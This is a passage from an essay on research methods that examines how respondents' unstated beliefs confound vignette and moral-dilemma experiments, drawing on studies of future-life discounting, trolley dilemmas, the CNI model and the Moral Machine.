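| 15 | −7.5 | 0 | +7.5 | +15 |

The effect of status disappears if the assumed difference in remaining years of life accounts for all 15 points, for example ten years at 1.5 points each. If it accounts for more than 15, the effect changes sign. With ten years at two points each, respondents would save a homeless person more often than a housed person with the same number of years left to live, although the raw data show a penalty for homelessness.

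Beliefs can also cancel an effect. Respondents who mildly resent the rich (−8) but assume that an executive supports a family (+8) will spare executives and other people equally often, and the researcher will conclude that wealth doesn't matter to them.

Correcting for an average belief can go wrong even when the average is accurate. Suppose half of the respondents assume that the homeless person has 20 fewer years and give each year two points, while the other half assume no difference and give years no weight. The averages are still ten years and one point, but the years now account for 20 points (half of 40), so the remainder is +5 instead of −5. This problem is realistic because people who care most about years of life are probably the most likely to think about them. The researcher therefore needs each respondent's belief as well as their choices.

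She also has to estimate the weight. The obvious way is to state the number of years in other vignettes and see how choices change with it, which works only if respondents believe the stated numbers.

### Information equivalence and the exclusion restriction

Dafoe and colleagues give the condition under which a researcher can ignore all the extra terms. Let *Z*ᵢ be the version that respondent *i* reads, with 1 for "homeless" and 0 for the alternative, and let *B*ᵢ be that respondent's background beliefs. Information equivalence holds if

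*B*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ = 0) for every *i*

This condition means that each respondent would have the same background beliefs whichever version they read. Every change in the sum above is then zero, leaving only the effect of the target belief. Nobody can observe the same person reading both versions for the first time, but if the condition holds, background beliefs should be the same on average in the two randomly assigned groups. A researcher can check this with a placebo test.

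The condition is closely related to a requirement of instrumental-variable analysis, a method for estimating causal effects from indirect interventions. Suppose a lottery decides which young men the army calls up, and an economist wants to know how military service affects later earnings. Soldiers and civilians differ in many ways, so she compares men with unlucky and lucky lottery numbers. The comparison is valid only if the number affects earnings solely through military service, a requirement called the exclusion restriction. The restriction fails if men with unlucky numbers stay at university to avoid the army, because education also affects earnings.

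In a vignette experiment, the label corresponds to the lottery number and the target belief to military service. If "homeless" makes respondents think of illness as well as housing, the label also affects their choice through illness, just as the lottery number also affected earnings through university.

Dafoe and colleagues list three more assumptions: respondents are randomly assigned to labels, the label one respondent reads does not affect another's answer, and the label changes the target belief for at least some people and never shifts it opposite to the intended direction. If all four assumptions hold, the measured effect has the same sign as the average effect of the target belief among people whose belief the label changed. To estimate the size of that effect, the researcher must also measure the belief and divide the measured effect by the share of people whose belief changed.

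In the doctor example, dividing the AMCE of 0.30 by 0.80 gives 0.375 rather than the correct 0.40, because the 20% who missed the point of the cross saw a patient, and this affected their choices. If they had seen another ordinary adult, they would have spared the figure half the time. The AMCE would then have been 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, and dividing by 0.80 would have recovered 0.40.

That error is small only because of the numbers chosen. Dafoe and colleagues write that when the exclusion restriction fails, the measured effect has no necessary relationship to the one the researcher wants to measure. In the table of remainders, for example, a measured penalty of 15 points is compatible with anything from a strong bias against homeless people to a strong bias in their favour. A researcher who can put limits on what respondents plausibly believe can rule out some of the table's cells.

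We should expect violations even from careful respondents. Dafoe and colleagues imagine a "realistic Bayesian", whose beliefs reflect how attributes go together in the real world and who updates them by the laws of probability. Suppose she thinks that one in ten adults is seriously ill, but four in ten homeless adults are. If a vignette tells her only that an adult is homeless, she should raise her estimate of the chance of illness from 10% to 40%. She can leave her estimate unchanged only if she thinks that housing and health are unrelated.

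This model also predicts that respondents will change their beliefs about the same factors that confound observational studies. For example, a study comparing how hospitals treat homeless and housed patients would have to adjust for how ill the patients were, and the vignette designer has the same problem even though she assigned the labels at random. Respondents who rely on stereotypes would also violate information equivalence, but their errors would follow the stereotype rather than the real correlations. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments in political science and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

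### When the inferred belief belongs in the result

One could reply that people do associate homelessness with a shorter life, that this association is part of how they treat homeless people, and that a researcher who removes it measures a reaction nobody has. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the research question.

All 15 points matter when an editor wants to know how readers will react to "homeless man" in a headline, as they would in any study of wording. They also matter for some forecasts. If ambulance dispatchers see only "no fixed address" on a screen and infer from it what the respondents inferred, the full 15 points are the best guide to what the dispatchers will do.

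Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009) make a similar argument in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* about surveys of what people would pay to reduce their health risks. People may also have mistaken beliefs when they make real purchases, so a model meant to predict purchases should perhaps leave the mistakes in.

If the question is instead how becoming homeless affects the way other people treat someone, only part of the inferred belief belongs in the answer. Dafoe and colleagues count a feature as background only if the target attribute does not affect it in reality. Suppose that losing a home itself takes six years off a person's life, and that the other four missing years come from illnesses people had before they lost their homes. The six points for the first effect are then a consequence of homelessness and should stay in, while the four for earlier illnesses are a distortion,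 so the answer is −11.

Researchers usually use dilemma experiments to support a stronger claim, such as that people value the lives of the homeless less. That claim requires subtracting all ten points, because someone with no bias against homeless people might still prefer to save whoever has longer to live. Studies of discrimination often face the same issue. Dafoe and colleagues cite one about Black and white welfare applicants, whose author wanted to separate racial animus from beliefs about the applicants' work ethic. If those beliefs vary with the applicant's race, researchers cannot interpret the difference in support as animus.

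The same answers can therefore support −15, −11 or −5, and the researcher has to state her question before anyone can tell whether an inferred belief is a problem. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2015) found that most survey experiments ask about the feature itself and not its wording, so an inferred belief usually is a problem.

Policy analysts often need to know both what people would pay given the risk they perceive and what they would pay if they believed the stated risk. Cameron and colleagues imagine a survey about cleaning up a toxic waste site in which a third of respondents believe the risk is ten times as high as the survey states. An analyst can estimate respondents' preferences using the risks they believed, then hold those preferences fixed and calculate what they would have paid had they believed the stated risk.

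### Lives saved now and lives saved later

Governments have to compare programmes that save lives at different times. Air bags start saving lives at once, while a ban on a carcinogen may prevent deaths decades later. Some economists have tried to learn from surveys how the public weighs lives saved now against lives saved later, and their results show how hard it is to distinguish what respondents value from what they believe.

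Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now unless the government acted, but the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Program A would save 100 lives now, and Program B would save 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the number of future lives or the delay, depending on the survey.

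Anyone who is indifferent between one life now and *N* lives in *T* years has an implied annual discount rate of ln(*N*) / *T*. The table gives the results for the median respondent. Its last column is an invented comparison, explained below.

| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Implied annual discount rate | Rate implied by 3% discounting plus doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 16.9% |
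| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% | 9.9% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 100 years | about 45 | 3.8% | 3.7% |

Many people favoured present lives much more strongly than the median respondent did. 47% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 in 100 years. About 10% chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives. Cropper and colleagues concluded that people attach less importance to saving lives in the future, and found it comforting that the public seemed to agree with the US budget office, which wanted agencies to discount future lives.

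The researchers had some evidence that respondents had taken the question seriously. More people chose the present programme when its share of the lives rose, and more chose it when the future programme was further off. But people who doubted the future programme would show the same pattern, because they too would want more future lives as compensation and might well doubt a programme more if its delay were longer.

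The reasons respondents gave are more informative. The researchers asked people who chose the present programme both times why they did so. In the poll with delays of 25 and 50 years, 31% said that technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, 32% said that one should live day by day, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. In the national survey, with delays of five and ten years, the shares were 23%, 21% and 11%.

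Of the reasons given, only "live day by day" sounds like a preference for the present itself. Someone who expects technology to save the future victims has rejected the stipulation that they will die unless the government acts. Cropper and colleagues concede that such people "may not be answering the question that we intended them to answer", though they add that the remark could also mean that future generations should look after themselves. They accept uncertainty as a legitimate reason, and it is one for choosing Program A, but it doesn't show that respondents value a future life less, because they were told that Program B *will* save those people.

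A variant of the added-beliefs model shows how much doubt could matter. Suppose a respondent thinks that each promised future life has only a probability *q* of being a life the programme really saves. She is indifferent when *N* × *q* × e^(−*rT*) = 1, where *r* is the rate at which she truly discounts future lives. Rearranging gives

implied rate = *r* + ln(1/*q*) / *T*

Doubt about whether the promised lives will be saved raises the inferred discount rate, most of all over short delays. If a respondent expects only half of them to be saved, her doubt adds 13.9 percentage points to the annual rate over five years but only 0.7 over a hundred. The last column of the table shows the rates that would be inferred if respondents had this level of doubt at every delay and truly discounted at 3% a year. These rates are close to the survey's figures and reproduce their steep fall as the delay grows,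 which Cropper and colleagues attributed to people discounting the near future more heavily.

The match is no evidence that respondents reasoned this way, because someone who believed every word of the vignette but counted any future life as half a present one would give exactly the same answers. No pattern of choices in this survey could distinguish doubt about government programmes from a moral view about future people.

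For doubt alone to explain the result, with no true discounting, the median respondent would have to expect only one in six of the promised lives to materialise after 25 years, and one in 45 after a century. That is a lot of doubt, but it is not absurd for someone who expects medicine to have solved the problem by then.

The same test rules out a belief-based explanation of another of their results. The median respondent treated saving one 20-year-old as equivalent to saving seven 60-year-olds. The survey gave no life expectancies, but the researchers calculated that a 20-year-old had only about three times as many years left as a 60-year-old. As they point out, hardly anyone can have believed the ratio was seven, so most respondents must have cared about something besides the number of years.

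People may also hold beliefs that do not affect their choices. In the national survey, 40% said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but these respondents were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the present programme.

### How the answer changed with the question

Responses depended on the wording, which suggests that the surveys did not measure a settled view about future lives. In written pretests, Cropper and colleagues described real programmes, such as burning or burying hazardous waste, and found that support for the future programme did not rise with the number of lives it saved. Respondents' explanations showed that many were reacting to incineration. The researchers therefore removed almost all detail from the final question, which left respondents to imagine how the programmes would work. Question order had a smaller effect.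 Discount rates for lives were about 20% lower when respondents answered the questions about lives before similar ones about money.

Reversing the trade-off made a larger difference. In *Saving Lives in the Present versus Saving Lives in the Future*, Johannesson and Johansson (1997) telephoned about 1,700 people. They asked one sample to compare 100 lives today with some number of future lives, and another to compare 100 future lives with some number today. Someone who equates 100 lives today with 600 later should equate 100 later with about 17 today, so the two versions should give the same discount rate, but the rates differed greatly. When 401 people later answered one of several other versions, the implied preference again varied dramatically, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation. The wordings differed, for instance, in whether they brought uncertainty to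 mind or suppressed it.

Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, asked 101 students to rate three ways of saving 24 people over three years: all in the first year, all in the last, or eight in each. Anyone who discounts future lives should rate the first-year option highest, but the students tended to favour the even spread. This may reflect a real concern for fairness between years. It may also partly reflect the rating scale, which ran from a "relatively poor distribution of lives" to an excellent one, so students could have thought they were meant to judge evenness.

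Unlike these comparisons, a survey by Cameron and colleagues about private health risks measured what respondents believed about the timing. Respondents could choose either of two programmes of tests and treatment, or neither. Each programme would start reducing their risk of a particular illness at a stated age. After each choice, respondents said when they thought the benefits would start for them. They gave a time in 13,884 cases, and it matched the stated time in only 30% of these, was earlier in 59% and was later in 11%. In another 1,156 cases, they said they would never benefit.

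The researchers let the weights in their statistical model vary with the gap between the stated and the believed delay, then calculated what people would have paid if there were no gap. For a 45-year-old on $42,000 a year, the value of cutting the immediate risk of sudden death by one in a million rose from $4.57 to $6.10. The value of the same reduction 20 years ahead fell from $2.43 to below zero, which the researchers treat as zero. Before the correction, respondents looked more patient than they were, because many were paying for distant benefits they expected to arrive early. In the surveys of public programmes, by contrast, doubts about the future would have made people look less patient. The correction sometimes raised the value of distant benefits. For a 30-year-old facing a year of non-fatal illness in 20 years' time, the value rose from $1.54 to $1.94.

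The corrected figures depend on how well the follow-up question measured what respondents believed, and that question could itself be read in more than one way. It asked when respondents would "begin to value highly" the reduction in risk. A person who accepted that the illness was 20 years away might still have answered "immediately", because she would enjoy the peace of mind from the first day. The model would then have classified her as rejecting the stated delay. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have been less than ideal.

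## Do people believe the outcomes that a sacrificial dilemma states?

In a sacrificial dilemma, harming one person would save several others. The two best-known versions involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you can stop it by pushing someone off a bridge into its path, which will kill them. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the person, as Greene, Cushman and colleagues note in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009).

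Psychologists usually call the decision to kill "utilitarian", because it minimises deaths, and the refusal "deontological", because it respects a rule against killing. In both cases, killing one person saves five, so researchers tend to look to the act itself to explain why responses differ, such as the stronger emotional reaction to pushing someone.

Researchers who treat a refusal to push as a deontological judgment assume that respondents believe the vignette. Someone who doubts that a human body can stop a trolley may expect a push to leave six people dead instead of five. If she refuses for that reason, she has compared numbers of deaths as a utilitarian would, but the researcher will record a deontological answer.

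### What respondents expect to happen

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, wrote two dilemmas and asked people what they thought would happen in them. In the car dilemma, the participant is driving a truck towards a car that has stopped near a cliff with five people inside, and can avoid it only by hitting a passer-by. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent person called James off a cliff. Participants said which option was morally better, then estimated the probability of four outcomes:

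- the five survive if the participant kills the one
- the one dies if the participant kills him
- the five die if the participant does not kill
- the one survives if the participant does not kill

In the first experiment, 82% of the people who read the car dilemma chose to kill, compared with 47% of those who read the hostage dilemma. The vignettes mentioned only the deaths, so participants might have doubted that anyone would survive just because they hadn't been told so. In a second experiment, with 401 people, Shou and Song stated all four outcomes, for example that "James will die and the five people will not die". The pattern was much the same. Their regression results imply that participants gave the five an average chance of survival of about 74% if they hit the passer-by in the car dilemma, but only about 40% if they pushed James in the hostage dilemma. The lower estimate is understandable,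 since the hostages would survive only if the gangster kept his word.

These estimates were correlated with participants' choices. The odds of choosing to kill were 2.2 times as high with a one-standard-deviation increase in the estimated chance that the five would survive after a killing. They were about 1.75 times as high with a similar increase in the estimated chance that the five would otherwise die, and roughly half as high with a similar increase in the estimated chance that the victim would die.

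Shou and Song also calculated the expected value of each option and concluded that nearly everyone expected a better outcome from killing, even those who refused to do it. But their printed formula subtracts the probability that people escape death, which should be added to count survivors. With the sign corrected, the average estimates imply 3.9 survivors in the car dilemma if the participant kills and 1.9 if not. In the hostage dilemma, both figures are about 2, so a participant with average beliefs who cared only about the number of survivors would have had almost no reason to push James.

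In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 18 dilemmas from earlier research, adapting each to trade five lives for one. Nine were "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case, and nine were "impersonal" ones like the switch case. The researchers analysed the answers of 84 people recruited online, who each judged all 18.

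Although the vignettes used the word "will", only 13.6% of estimates gave the five a 100% chance of surviving after a killing. Participants were surer that the victim would die, with 37.8% of estimates at 100%. Answers also clustered at 50%, which some participants may have chosen to mean they had no idea.

The table shows the average estimates for three of the dilemmas. The number of extra survivors is a calculation from these averages.

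| Dilemma | Five survive if you kill | One dies if you kill | One survives if you don't | Five die if you don't | Extra survivors from killing | Chose to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | – |
| Switch (impersonal) | 84% | 80% | 78% | 77% | 2.5 | 55% |
| Bikers (impersonal) | 72% | 76% | 67% | 64% | 1.4 | 51% |
| Footbridge (personal) | 69% | 86% | 87% | 75% | 1.4 | 24% |

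Participants therefore expected a smaller benefit from pushing someone off the footbridge than from diverting the trolley, but they still expected the push to save lives on balance. They expected about the same benefit from killing in the bikers dilemma, where twice as many of them chose to kill, so something other than the expected number of survivors must have put people off pushing.

### Did the beliefs shape the choices?

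Participants may have chosen first and then adjusted their estimates to justify the choice. Shou and Song tested this in their second experiment by asking some participants for their estimates before they chose. They gave others a third option in which nobody died, such as negotiating with the gangster until the police came. About nine in ten chose it and so didn't have to justify killing or refusing to kill, yet their estimates for the two original options were similar to everyone else's.

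Shou and colleagues ran a comparable check on four of their 18 dilemmas by adding either an obviously better option or an obviously worse one, such as spreading toxic fumes through an entire hospital. They found no significant change in the estimates. This check is weaker because the same people answered every version and may have repeated their earlier estimates.

Both checks are evidence against after-the-fact justification, but a common cause could still explain the link between beliefs and choices. Horror at the idea of pushing someone could make a person refuse to do it and also doubt that it would work. Shou and colleagues suspect that emotion biases probability estimates.

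Experiments that vary the stated probabilities are better evidence that doubt affects choices. Shou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the victim's death was certain. Most participants who had chosen to kill changed their minds as soon as the chance that the five would otherwise die dropped below 100%. Some preferred a 50% chance of five deaths to the certain death of one person, although that gamble would result in 2.5 deaths on average. A little doubt affected these participants' choices much more than the expected number of deaths can explain.

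### "Will" and "100%"

A participant may give a low estimate because they reject the stipulation, or because they don't take "will" to mean that the outcome is certain. People often use the word for what they expect, as in "the battery will last for an hour and a half". If the wording causes the low estimates, a more explicit statement should change them.

Shou and colleagues tested this with 272 people and eight dilemmas. One group of 138 read outcomes in words, such as "the five workers will survive". The other 134 read them as numbers, such as "100% chance five workers survive". The published table gives the share who chose to kill in seven of the eight dilemmas:

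| Dilemma | "Will" | "100%" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 78.3% | 82.1% | 3.8 |
| Miners | 81.9% | 87.3% | 5.4 |
| Footbridge | 35.5% | 43.3% | 7.8 |
| Bikers | 70.3% | 80.6% | 10.3 |
| Lifeboat | 71.0% | 81.3% | 10.3 |
| Floods | 79.0% | 89.6% | 10.6 |
| Burning | 52.9% | 67.2% | 14.3 |

The average difference is about nine percentage points. In Shou and colleagues' statistical model, "100%" multiplied the odds of choosing to kill by 4.3 (p = .003), but the raw odds ratios are much smaller, from 1.3 to 2.3. One likely reason is that the model estimates the effect on a given individual, whereas the raw shares include many people who would kill, or refuse to, whatever the wording. The nine-point difference is a better guide to how much the wording would change a study's results.

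Certainty favoured killing even though "100%" also made the victim's death certain. More lives depend on the other outcomes. By the calculation in the earlier table, a participant who moved from the average beliefs about the footbridge to complete certainty would expect killing to produce 4 extra survivors instead of 1.4.

The experiment does not establish that this happened, because the researchers did not ask these participants for their estimates. They acknowledge that numbers may also encourage people to think analytically, which could make them readier to trade one life for five without changing what they believe. But the experiment may understate the effect of a bare "will", because its vignettes included the word "surely". People in the "will" group were much readier to kill than participants in the 18-dilemma study (78% against 55% in the switch case), although they also came from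 a different recruitment site.

When every outcome was stated as 100% certain, 57% of people still declined to push the man off the footbridge. Some may have doubted that certainty, while others presumably accepted it and objected to the push anyway, which is how researchers had interpreted refusals.

### How much of the gap between dilemmas remains?

If beliefs explained why people answer the two kinds of dilemma differently, the difference should disappear among people with the same beliefs. Researchers can approximate this comparison with a regression that includes both the probability estimates and the type of dilemma.

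In the study of 18 dilemmas, the odds of choosing to kill were still about 3.5 times as high in impersonal dilemmas as in personal ones after the model included all four estimates (b = 0.63, with the two types coded 1 and −1). The raw counts give a ratio of about 2.5. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because the model also allows for differences between respondents, but they give no sign that beliefs account for most of the difference between the two types of dilemma.

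Shou and Song's results are less clear. The gap between the car and hostage dilemmas remained in their first experiment (p = .002) but was not significant in the second (p = .099), and they suggest that beliefs may account for much of it. However, if they coded the dilemmas as they did elsewhere in the paper, the adjusted odds of killing were still about 1.7 times as high in the car dilemma as in the hostage dilemma, compared with 3.9 times in the raw counts. Beliefs would then explain a substantial share of the gap, though the estimate is too imprecise to say how large.

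It makes sense that beliefs mattered more in the comparison between the car and hostage dilemmas. Estimates of whether the five would survive after a killing differed by about 34 points between those two dilemmas, but by only nine points on average between the impersonal and personal dilemmas (78% against 69%).

Greene and colleagues had tried to control for beliefs eight years earlier. They called the tendency to unknowingly replace a dilemma's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones "unconscious realism". They asked participants to suspend disbelief and excluded the 31 out of 664 who said they could not or would not. The rest rated how acceptable an act was, then estimated the chances that its real-world consequences would be as described, worse or better.

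Participants who expected worse consequences found the act less acceptable (p = .02), as unconscious realism would predict. But how the victim reached the tracks also mattered. In one version of the footbridge case, a bystander pushes a workman off with a pole, and in another, the bystander stands next to him and presses a switch that drops him through a trapdoor. After adjustment for expectations, participants still rated the push as less acceptable than the drop, by 0.40 standard deviations (p = .006). Greene and colleagues attribute this difference to "personal force", meaning that the agent's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim.

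This comparison is more convincing than one between the switch and footbridge cases, because doubts about whether a man's body can stop a trolley apply equally to the push and trapdoor versions. Participants could still have thought the push was more likely to fail, but the researchers asked them about the consequences and took their answers into account in the analysis.

Greene and colleagues caution that the estimates they used to measure expectations may be rationalisations, and that a correlation between these estimates and moral judgements does not show that one causes the other. Their question was also about the real world, so someone who accepted the story for the sake of argument could report doubts that had played no part in her judgement.

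### Which option do the norms and consequences favour?

Respondents can believe every stated outcome and still disagree with the designer about which outcome is better or which option a moral norm forbids. This possibility is central to a dispute about the CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and four colleagues introduced in 2017. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

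The model addresses a weakness of the standard dilemmas. Pushing the man off the footbridge produces the better outcome, but it also breaks a norm and requires action. Someone who refuses may care about the norm or may prefer to do nothing. To separate these motives, Gawronski and his colleagues wrote four versions of each of six dilemmas.

In the transplant dilemma, you are a surgeon with five accident victims who need organs and a patient who has been in a coma for weeks and is unlikely to wake up. Depending on the version, you can either end his life support to take his organs or stop a colleague who plans to do so. The versions also differ in whether the five will die without the organs or have serious health problems for life. The table shows how the designers classified each version and how many participants in their first study found the action acceptable, as reported in *On the validity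 of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020).

| Action | What the five face without organs | Norm favours | Consequences favour | Found action acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End life support | Death | Inaction | Action | 26.4% |
| End life support | Health problems | Inaction | Inaction | 19.9% |
| Stop the colleague | Health problems | Action | Action | 77.6% |
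| Stop the colleague | Death | Action | Inaction | 67.2% |

In the model, consequences determine a person's answer with probability C. If they do not, the norm determines it with probability N. If neither does, the person favours inaction with probability I. The chance that someone accepts the action is therefore:

- norm against, consequences for: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- both against: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
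- both for: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- norm for, consequences against: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, as does subtracting the fourth from the third. In the transplant data, these differences are 6.5 and 10.4 points, so C is about 0.08. The corresponding differences for the norm average 49 points, which gives an N of about 0.54. Participants appear to care a great deal about the norm and very little about the consequences.

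About one in five participants accepted ending a patient's life support merely to spare others health problems, which the designers had classified as wrong by both norms and consequences. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, called such answers "perverse". They thought that some came from inattention and many from respondents who saw the norms or consequences differently. When they asked participants which option, if either, a rule favoured, many gave answers that conflicted with the designers' classification.

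Respondents could easily doubt the outcomes stated in the transplant dilemma. In a follow-up paper, Baron and Goodwin (2021) point out that conditions treated with transplants can be very serious, sometimes requiring dialysis. A respondent may also see little wrong in ending the life of a comatose patient who will presumably die anyway. She would then be following both norms and consequences as she understands them, but in the model, her answer counts as a preference for action.

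### The reply and the rejoinder

Gawronski and colleagues replied that the model describes patterns of behaviour, not what people consciously think. Someone may reliably avoid causing harm because the idea repels her, even if she can't name a rule. In their view, participants only need to answer "as if" they agreed with the designers' classification.

They offered two pieces of evidence that participants believe the stated outcomes. The model's predictions deviated significantly from the data in only two of 23 published studies, and N was above zero in every study, except in one subsample of people with high psychopathy scores.

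People can follow a norm they cannot name, so Baron and Goodwin's question about rules is not a decisive test. But the model's good fit is weak evidence that people read the dilemmas as intended. The model describes four percentages with three parameters, so its fit tests only whether consequences have the same effect under both norms. A misreading will pass that test if it lowers acceptance equally in certain pairs of versions.

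In an example from Baron and Goodwin's follow-up, the four acceptance rates, in the order of the equations above, are 50%, 10%, 90% and 50%, which makes C 0.40 and N 0.67. Now suppose respondents find the benefits of acting unclear in both versions where the consequences are meant to favour action, so acceptance there falls by 20 points, to 30% and 70%. C drops to 0.20 and N to 0.50, even though respondents' values have not changed and the model still fits perfectly.

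Gawronski and colleagues also checked each dilemma separately and found a problem with the abduction dilemma, in which a president decides whether to pay a ransom for a journalist whom guerrillas threaten to behead. The designers classified vetoing the payment as breaking a norm and approving it as following one. This difference had no effect on the answers in six of eight studies, and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. In the first study, an average of 55% accepted the veto, while 44% accepted paying. Many respondents may have had a different norm in mind, such as never paying kidnappers.

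The researchers recommended dropping this dilemma and reanalysed their data without it. Statistical significance was unchanged in 23 of 24 comparisons between groups, but the estimates themselves were less stable. N, the estimated sensitivity to norms, rose in 15 of the 16 groups. Among men in the first study it rose from 0.15 to 0.23, so including one misclassified dilemma out of six had lowered their estimate by about a third.

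The two sides disagree most sharply about psychopathy. In one study, people with low psychopathy scores had an N of 0.36 and a C of 0.27, while those with high scores had an N of 0.00 and a C of 0.13. Gawronski and colleagues conclude that people high in psychopathy care less about both norms and consequences, which fits what psychologists know about them. Baron and Goodwin reanalysed data from a related study and found that high scorers gave many more perverse answers. High scorers also made more utilitarian choices overall, but this association disappeared when Baron and Goodwin accounted for perverse answers (the coefficient fell from 0.11 to −0.01).

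That result is inconclusive because people who really don't care about norms or consequences will also give more perverse answers, so adjusting for those answers may remove the trait under study. To separate indifference from misreading or carelessness, researchers would have to find out how the same people understood the scenarios.

Baron and Goodwin showed that perverse answers can be rare. They asked 118 people to choose between medical programmes. Equal treatment was the only norm, and the consequences were given as numbers. One choice, for example, was between a vaccine for all adults that cuts new cases by 30% and one for half of them that cuts cases by 35%. When the same programme was both fairer and more effective, fewer than 3% of answers favoured the other. These seemed to be careless errors, since they came disproportionately from people who answered quickly. The result supports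 the view that many of the perverse answers in the CNI dilemmas come from unclear scenarios, but the comparison is not exact because the new scenarios did not require anyone to kill.

Baron and Goodwin regard the norms and consequences in most other dilemma research as clear. The footbridge case does clearly state who will live and who will die, but Shou and colleagues' participants gave the five only a 69% chance of surviving after the push. The CNI dilemmas avoid some of that disbelief because, as Gawronski and Ng note in a later review, they are plausible and based on real events. However, people know more about comas and transplants than about stopping trolleys with bodies, so they can bring more of their own beliefs to the CNI dilemmas.

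## What did the figures in the Moral Machine mean to its players?

The dilemmas discussed so far described in words who would live and who would die. The Moral Machine, a website where players choose whom a driverless car should spare, showed them only drawings unless they asked for more information. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Its best-known conclusions are about age, status and fitness, which players had to recognise from small stylised figures.

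### How the game worked

In every scenario, the car's brakes had failed, and it would kill one of two groups of one to five characters depending on whether it stayed on course or swerved. Awad and colleagues used 20 types of character: an ordinary man and woman, an elderly man and woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, male and female executives, doctors and athletes, a large man and a large woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A skull marked the characters who would die. A button below each outcome opened a written description of the car's situation, the characters and what would happen to them. The designers hid this text by default to reduce cognitive load.

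A session had 13 scenarios. Two scenarios tested each of six attributes (species, number, age, gender, fitness and "social value"), and the last was random. The first twelve also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site opened in English and later added nine languages. For each of these, two bilingual native speakers translated the text and then translated it back. Back-translation can catch mistranslated words, but it can't detect whether people in another country mistake a drawn figure for a different character.

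Players most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more characters, the young, people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, pedestrians, and whichever group the car would spare by staying on course. The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means players spared the younger group in about 75% of choices between a younger and an older one. The AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06. Estimates for individual countries ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for status, and from 0.05 to 0.25 for fitness.

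Even "the young" is a broader label than it seems, because the age scenarios paired children with elderly people, children with ordinary adults, and ordinary adults with elderly people. If the program drew these pairings equally often, a third of the one-on-one scenarios contained no elderly person, and another third contained no child. The 0.49 is an average over all three comparisons, although the supplement describes it as a preference for young over elderly characters.

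### What each figure could stand for

The figures for social value and fitness are more open to interpretation than those for age, since hardly anyone will mistake a boy for an old man. The table includes competing readings that players might have had, but these are not findings about how players read the figures.

| Figure | Level the designers assigned | Rival reading | What sparing or sacrificing the figure would then reflect |
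|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | High social value | Someone with a family to support | Concern for dependants |
| Homeless person | Low social value | Someone ill, with few years left | A preference for saving more years of life |
| Criminal | Low social value | Someone fleeing a robbery | A wish to stop or punish a crime |
| Pregnant woman | High social value | Two lives | A preference for saving more lives |
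| Doctor | High social value | Someone who could treat other casualties | A preference for saving more lives |
| Doctor | High social value | A patient | A reaction to illness |
| Large man or woman | Low fitness | Someone in poor health | A preference for saving more years of life |
| Athlete | High fitness | Someone quick enough to jump clear | Doubt that the athlete would die |

Most of these readings would enlarge the effect the designers were measuring, but some would shrink it. A player who thinks an athlete might leap out of the way has a reason to steer towards the athlete, and a player who assumes a homeless person has already had a hard life may want to save that person first.

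The designers used the pregnant woman in two ways. They gave her high social value in the experiment's design, but in the article, Awad and colleagues illustrate the preference for sparing the *young* by noting that players most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Including her makes sense if players were thinking of the unborn child, but then her high ranking is weak evidence of how much they value mothers-to-be as members of society.

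The criminal ranked second from bottom, below the dog and above the cat. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall took this to mean that people favour "prioritizing dogs over criminals", which he called unethical. The ranking compares how often players spared each figure with how often they spared an ordinary adult, so it is not a count of choices between a dog and a criminal. It also matters what kind of criminal players imagined. A player could easily accept steering towards an armed robber in mid-escape but be appalled at steering towards someone who served a sentence for fraud ten years ago.

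### From "social value" to rich and poor

The social value scenarios used three tiers of characters. Homeless people and criminals were at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and pregnant women, executives and doctors at the top. According to a footnote in the supplement, "social value" refers to how people commonly perceive these characters, and the researchers do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

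For the published result, the Moral Machine researchers renamed the attribute "social status" and dropped every scenario that contained a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal, to make the result easier to interpret. The supplement describes the remaining scenarios as a comparison between homeless people and executives, but the exclusions don't remove ordinary men and women. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) reproduces a guide to the data columns, which confirms that both the high and low levels of status include ordinary men and women.

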